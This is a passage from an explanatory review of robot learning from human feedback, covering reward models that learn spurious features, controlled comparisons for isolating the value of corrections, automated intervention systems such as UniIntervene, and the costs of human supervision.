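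Rho and colleagues also tested an earlier method, FDPP, retraining its reward model in every round with 50 newly labelled attempts. FDPP beat PrefPI on one of three steering tasks but made no meaningful progress on another. It did much worse when the goal was simply to improve task success. The researchers suspect that 50 attempts were too few to train an accurate reward model.

The clips also come from wherever the robot is practising. If it practises only in the first kitchen, people can correct a reward that favours spinning, but every new clip still shows the saucer in sunlight.

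Comparisons from varied scenes can remove that ambiguity. Suppose one comparison in ten comes from the second kitchen, where the saucer is shaded and the counter is sunlit, so the two features rank the options in opposite orders. The correct weights of 1 and 0 still have an average loss of 0.31, but the loss for 0.3 and 0.7 rises from 0.31 to 0.37, so training now favors the correct weights.

That reason may be too weak. In the grid worlds with changed surroundings, about 10% of training cases were also exceptions, but reward models still often learned the wrong goal. Developers would probably do better to break suspicious coincidences deliberately, for example by moving the saucer out of the sun in half of the clips. For the feeding robot, they could include attempts in which the spoon goes past the mouth.

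Designers can also leave irrelevant information out of the reward model's input. This greatly improved the reaching robot but didn't help the feeding robot, whose mistake involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Leaving out a joint speed is easy when the input is a list of numbers. It is harder with camera images, because the same pixels record both the sunlight and the saucer, and somebody has to notice that the two always appear together.

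## How much of the gain comes from the human feedback itself?

A robot trained with human feedback has usually also practised for longer and recorded more data than its baseline, often in the place where researchers later test it. Any of these differences could explain a better score, but a suitable comparison can rule each one out.

| Rival explanation | Why the score could rise anyway | Comparison that removes it |
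|---|---|---|
| More robot data | Any extra recordings would have helped | Equal hours of new demonstrations in the same conditions |
| Data from the test conditions | The robot has already seen the second kitchen | A test in a third kitchen, or a baseline with ordinary data from the second |
| More training | The network had more updates | The same number of extra updates on the old data |
| Weaker baseline | The baseline had a worse starting model or less tuning | The same starting model and equal tuning for both |

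When the feedback consists of success labels or preferences, researchers can also train two controllers on the same rollouts, one with the human labels and one without. Any systematic difference between the two must then come from the labels.

Suppose the cup robot succeeds in 40% of attempts in kitchens it has never seen. More training on its old data raises this to 43%, and adding an hour of new demonstrations from several practice kitchens raises it to 55%. Adding an hour of corrections from the same practice kitchens, instead of the demonstrations, raises it to 62%. Researchers could accurately report a 22-point gain after training on corrections, but demonstrations would have produced 15 of those points. The other 7 points are also much harder to measure. By the usual formula, detecting the difference between 55% and 62% takes about 770 attempts with each controller, compared with about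 80 for the difference between 40% and 62%.

### Comparisons with equal data

Two experiments described earlier come close to isolating the effect of human corrections. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, an hour of recordings with corrections helped more than an hour of new demonstrations. Sirius did worse when the same recordings were weighted without regard to whether they came just before or during a takeover. Both experiments tested familiar tasks, so they show that corrections improve performance but don't show whether they improve robustness.

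A more detailed comparison on the same data uses comments from an AI model instead of a person. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added an unknown offset to every motor command of a simulated robot, so its hand kept going off course. The offset was either the same in every attempt or drawn at random for each one. Claude Opus 5.5 watched the camera images, compared the commanded motion with the actual motion, and wrote comments such as "push right, slightly".

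The table shows success on nine tasks that were not included in the comment training. All four trained versions learned from the same episodes.

| Version | Constant offset | Random offset |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no comments | 9% | 42% |
| Original controller, comments added to its instruction | 0% | 16% |
| Trained without the comments | 0% | 22% |
| Trained with comments that the whole network reads | 2% | 42% |
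| Trained with comments that only the motion-generating part reads | 22% | 53% |
| The same, with special markers and swapped comments | 82% | 80% |

The comments made the original controller perform worse because they changed its actions even though it could not interpret them. A version given extra training without comments was no better than the original. The gain therefore depended on both the comments and a way of training the controller to use them.

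The largest improvement came after the researchers added swapped comments. In the original episodes, each situation came with only one comment, so the network could learn the right motion without using the comment. For half of the training clips, the researchers substituted a comment about a different offset and changed the target motion to match, so the network had to use the comment to get the motion right. With eight times as many episodes, success reached 87% and 84%.

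Many other experiments lack a comparison of this kind. *Beyond Action Residuals* (Yu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) refined imitation-trained controllers with reinforcement learning, using a person's verdict on each attempt as the reward. On the hardest task, putting banknotes into a wallet, 12.5 hours of supervised practice raised the success rate from 20% to 77.5%. The original 100 demonstrations had taken 2.5 hours, so people could have recorded about 500 more in 12.5 hours. The paper does not compare the result with a controller trained on 600 demonstrations. Such a controller might also have done far better than 20%.

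Yu and colleagues also tested the refined controllers under ten new conditions, including a real egg in place of a model egg and people moving objects during an attempt. The controllers succeeded in 69% of attempts. The researchers did not test the original controllers under the same conditions, so the practice may have made the robots more robust, or the original controllers may already have coped with many of these changes.

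### Getting variety without feedback

People can also prepare a robot for new conditions by demonstrating the task under varied conditions. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 10,563 demonstrations in which a person shared the workspace with a two-armed robot. For each of four tasks, they trained some controllers on about 200 of these demonstrations and others on about 200 recorded without the person, using the same number of training steps. They then tested both with a person present.

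The demonstrations with a person helped most when the person and the robot had to reach into the same space. They made no difference when the robot had to serve a particular donut, because the written instruction already specified which one. This comparison rules out more training and more demonstrations as explanations. It shows the value of data from the test conditions alone, without corrections or success labels.

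In the same work, π0.5 was also given extra training on 41 other *HABIT* tasks, and then needed only 50 demonstrations of waste sorting to match a version that had learned from 200. This result is harder to interpret because the extra training also gave it thousands more recordings from the same robot and 16,500 more training steps. It made far fewer ordinary handling mistakes afterwards, and demonstrations without a person might have had the same effect.

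Song and colleagues also changed the people and the background that the robot saw, without further training:

| Change | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| New clothing colours, six tasks | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| New people with different builds, six tasks | 75.8% | 64.2% |
| New background, waste sorting | 65% | 65% |
| New background, food storage | 70% | 65% |
| Two people instead of one, waste sorting | 65% | 65% |

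The researchers describe the losses as modest. New clothing and new people each lowered success by about 11 percentage points. Across both conditions, the robot succeeded in 155 of 240 attempts, compared with 91 of 120 without either change, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the extra failures were handling mistakes. The robot still usually moved out of people's way, but it had more trouble following the pointing gestures of people with unfamiliar builds.

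Song and colleagues suspect that the robot coped as well as it did because they had varied the clothing and the people in the demonstrations. That is plausible and fits *Universal Manipulation Interface*, where varied locations helped a lot. But they did not train a comparison controller on demonstrations with one person in one outfit, so they can't tell how much the variety contributed.

Simulation can provide variety without any demonstrations. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk on simulated hills, steps and stairs. A teacher controller first learned by trial and error, using information available only in the simulator. A second controller, which could sense only the robot's own body and movement, then learned from the teacher. When the researchers trained the second controller directly by trial and error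 with the same reward, it never learned to balance and walk. The teacher therefore took the place of a human demonstrator. *Learn to Teach* (2024) adapts this approach to humanoid robots on varied terrain and is designed to need less practice.

The choice of training terrain also mattered for the four-legged robot. Success on the test terrains was significantly lower when the simulator picked training terrains evenly from the whole range than when it matched their difficulty to the robot's current ability. On terrain that was too hard, the robot fell early and learned little.

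This method suits walking because a controller that relies on body sensors isn't affected by a new lamp or wallpaper. A robot that handles cups would also need realistic images of kitchens. In both cases, a person has to choose which variations the simulator includes.

### Can software replace the supervisor?

HIL-SERL needs a person to correct the robot throughout training. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, handed most of this work to software in three steps:

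1. A network predicts how far the task has progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. If progress stalls for several steps, the software takes over.
3. It searches a memory of past interventions for a similar problem and moves the robot towards a good state that followed.

The second step uses a risk score:

risk = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

V is the predicted progress, ΔVᵢ is how much it changed i steps ago, and ε is the change expected per step. The factor γ is less than 1, so older steps get less weight. If the expected change is 0.02 per step and the robot makes no progress for three steps, the sum is 0.054 with γ = 0.9. The risk is then 0.033 at 40% progress and 0.005 at 90%, so the software is less likely to interrupt a robot that has nearly finished.

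*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor against both systems a few months later. The table shows average success on five real tasks in each study, and the share of training steps in which a person controlled the robot.

| System | Success, first study | Human control, first study | Success, second study | Human control, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
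| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Deng and colleagues report that UniIntervene had 8.6% higher success and 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL. Both figures are relative, and the absolute gain in success is 7 percentage points. With 100 test attempts per system, a gain of that size could easily be due to chance, and it did not recur in the second study. On tube insertion, which was in both studies, UniIntervene succeeded more often than HIL-SERL in the first (70% vs. 60%) but less often in the second (73% vs. 85%). The reduction in human control did recur, so it is better supported than the gain in success.

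UniIntervene++ learns when to let the controller work alone and when to give it one of two kinds of automatic help. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration. The other runs a task program of movements and gripper commands, for example to reopen the gripper and try a grasp again. The system also makes the controller work without help at regular intervals to measure how much it has improved.

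Lin and colleagues removed parts of the system on two tasks, moving a ring and folding a towel, while keeping the training time the same:

| Version | Ring | Towel |
|---|---|---|
| No help from software or people | 0% | 0% |
| No task program | 0% | 0% |
| No steering towards the demonstration | 50% | 47% |
| Both kinds of help, chosen at random with fixed odds | 75% | 80% |
| Full system | 88% | 85% |

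The robot needed help to learn these tasks in the time available, but the help did not have to come from a person. Across all five tasks, a person or software other than the learned controller controlled the robot for 56% of the steps in UniIntervene++, about the same as the 54% in HIL-SERL. People provided nearly all of this help in HIL-SERL, while software provided at least 95% of it in UniIntervene++. Software may also be more consistent, since human corrections can be uneven.

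Some of the human work was moved to an earlier stage, not eliminated. UniIntervene needs past interventions for its memory, and UniIntervene++ needs a successful demonstration and a suitable task program. Deng and colleagues warn that recovery may be less reliable for problems missing from the memory, and that people are still needed for rare, dangerous or unfamiliar failures. Those are the situations a robot is most likely to meet in a new place. Neither study tested its trained controllers in changed surroundings.

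*RoboThink* tested a mobile robot in simulated kitchens that were not in its training data. When the robot's commands were offset, training with the AI model's comments raised its success rate from 0% to 25% for one type of offset and from 3% to 30% for the other. The comments did not measurably help the robot with the unfamiliar kitchens themselves. Without an offset, it succeeded 50% of the time before training with the comments and 49% after.

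The robot may not even need an AI model to handle this fault. A text-only model that read a table of commanded and actual motions raised success to 78% and 76% on the original nine tasks. Zhang and colleagues also subtracted Claude's estimate of the offset directly from the untrained controller's commands, which gave 84% and 93%. That rule works only if someone already knows what kind of fault to expect.

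### What supervision costs

Supervised practice accumulated quickly in Yu and colleagues' real-world tasks, where a person watched the robot, reset the scene after every attempt and judged whether it had succeeded.

| Task | Demonstrations | Supervised practice |
|---|---|---|
| Put half an orange on a juicer | 100 in 1 hour | 370 attempts in 3.5 hours |
| Flip a model egg | 150 in 2 hours | 1,350 attempts in 8.5 hours |
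| Open a box | 82 in 1 hour | 330 attempts in 4 hours |
| Put banknotes into a wallet | 100 in 2.5 hours | 949 attempts in 12.5 hours |

In total, practice took 28.5 hours and demonstrations took 6.5 hours. Each attempt with the orange took about 34 seconds, including the reset, while saying whether it succeeded takes a second or two. Automating only that step would save little time, because somebody would still have to put the orange back.

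Having the robot practise separately in many places would take much longer than recording demonstrations there. Recording the 1,447 cup demonstrations from *Universal Manipulation Interface* in their 30 locations would take about 14 hours plus travel, at the orange task's pace of 100 an hour. Practising for 3.5 hours in each location would take 105 hours. The robot might need less practice in later locations, but people would still have to bring it there and watch it. Demonstrations recorded with hand-held grippers, or from people's own hands as in *DexRoam*, don't require moving the robot.

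Combinations make the problem worse, because four lamps, four counters, four camera positions and four sets of mugs give 256 conditions. A simulator can generate a new combination for every attempt, but a person has to set each one up.

Long sessions also tire people. The *HABIT* staff worked for 45 minutes and then rested for 15, mainly because the head-mounted camera was uncomfortable. On the same schedule, 28.5 hours of supervision would fill 38 hours of shifts. Tired supervisors probably react more slowly. If a supervisor took three seconds to react instead of the two that Sirius allows for, about seven more bad actions would stay in the training data.

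An untrained controller may try dangerous movements as it explores, a physical risk that recording demonstrations mostly avoids. In UniIntervene++, people took over mainly early in training, when the controller could still enter unsafe states. Training on the ring-moving task took 131 minutes, and a person controlled the robot for about 24 seconds of that. But if the supervisor has to be ready to take over at any time, training requires their attention for the full 131 minutes.

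One person might be able to supervise several robots. If ten robots each needed help 0.8% of the time, independently of one another, two or more would need it at once only about 0.3% of the time. At UniIntervene's rate of 18.8%, two or more would need help at once 59% of the time. But if all ten started training together, their dangerous early periods would overlap, and one person might not be enough.

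Human feedback is an expensive way to cover changes that somebody can list in advance. Varied demonstrations are probably cheaper for new rooms and clothing, and simulation is cheaper for terrain. Software can correct a steady error in the motors.

### Where people are hard to replace

Somebody has to decide what counts as success before software can recognise it. UniIntervene estimates progress from recordings already sorted into successes and failures. The sorting can be difficult. In the memory-module task, for example, a module that isn't quite in its slot looks almost the same as one that is, though a person can check whether the latch has closed.

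The owner may be the only one who knows what the robot should be doing. In one *RoboThink* experiment, the robot received an instruction for the wrong task, such as fetching cream cheese when the user wanted milk. It never completed the right task without help, but it did so in 96% of attempts when the AI model corrected the instruction. The AI model could do this because the researchers had given it the user's real request.

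People can also notice failures that nobody had thought to measure. In an early version of the waste-sorting task in *HABIT*, the operators stopped the robot's arms when a person came close, and the trained robot often collided with the person. Song and colleagues then told the operators to pull the arms back, and the robot learned to move out of the way. In other early demonstrations, the person pointed at an object immediately after the instruction, and the trained robot started moving before it had seen the gesture.

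People found this second problem by watching the robot, and the researchers fixed it with better demonstrations, in which the delay before the gesture varied up to 30 seconds. The new controller could then wait for as long as four minutes. These are observations from development, without success rates or a controlled comparison, but they suggest that the fix also works for delays longer than those in the training data.
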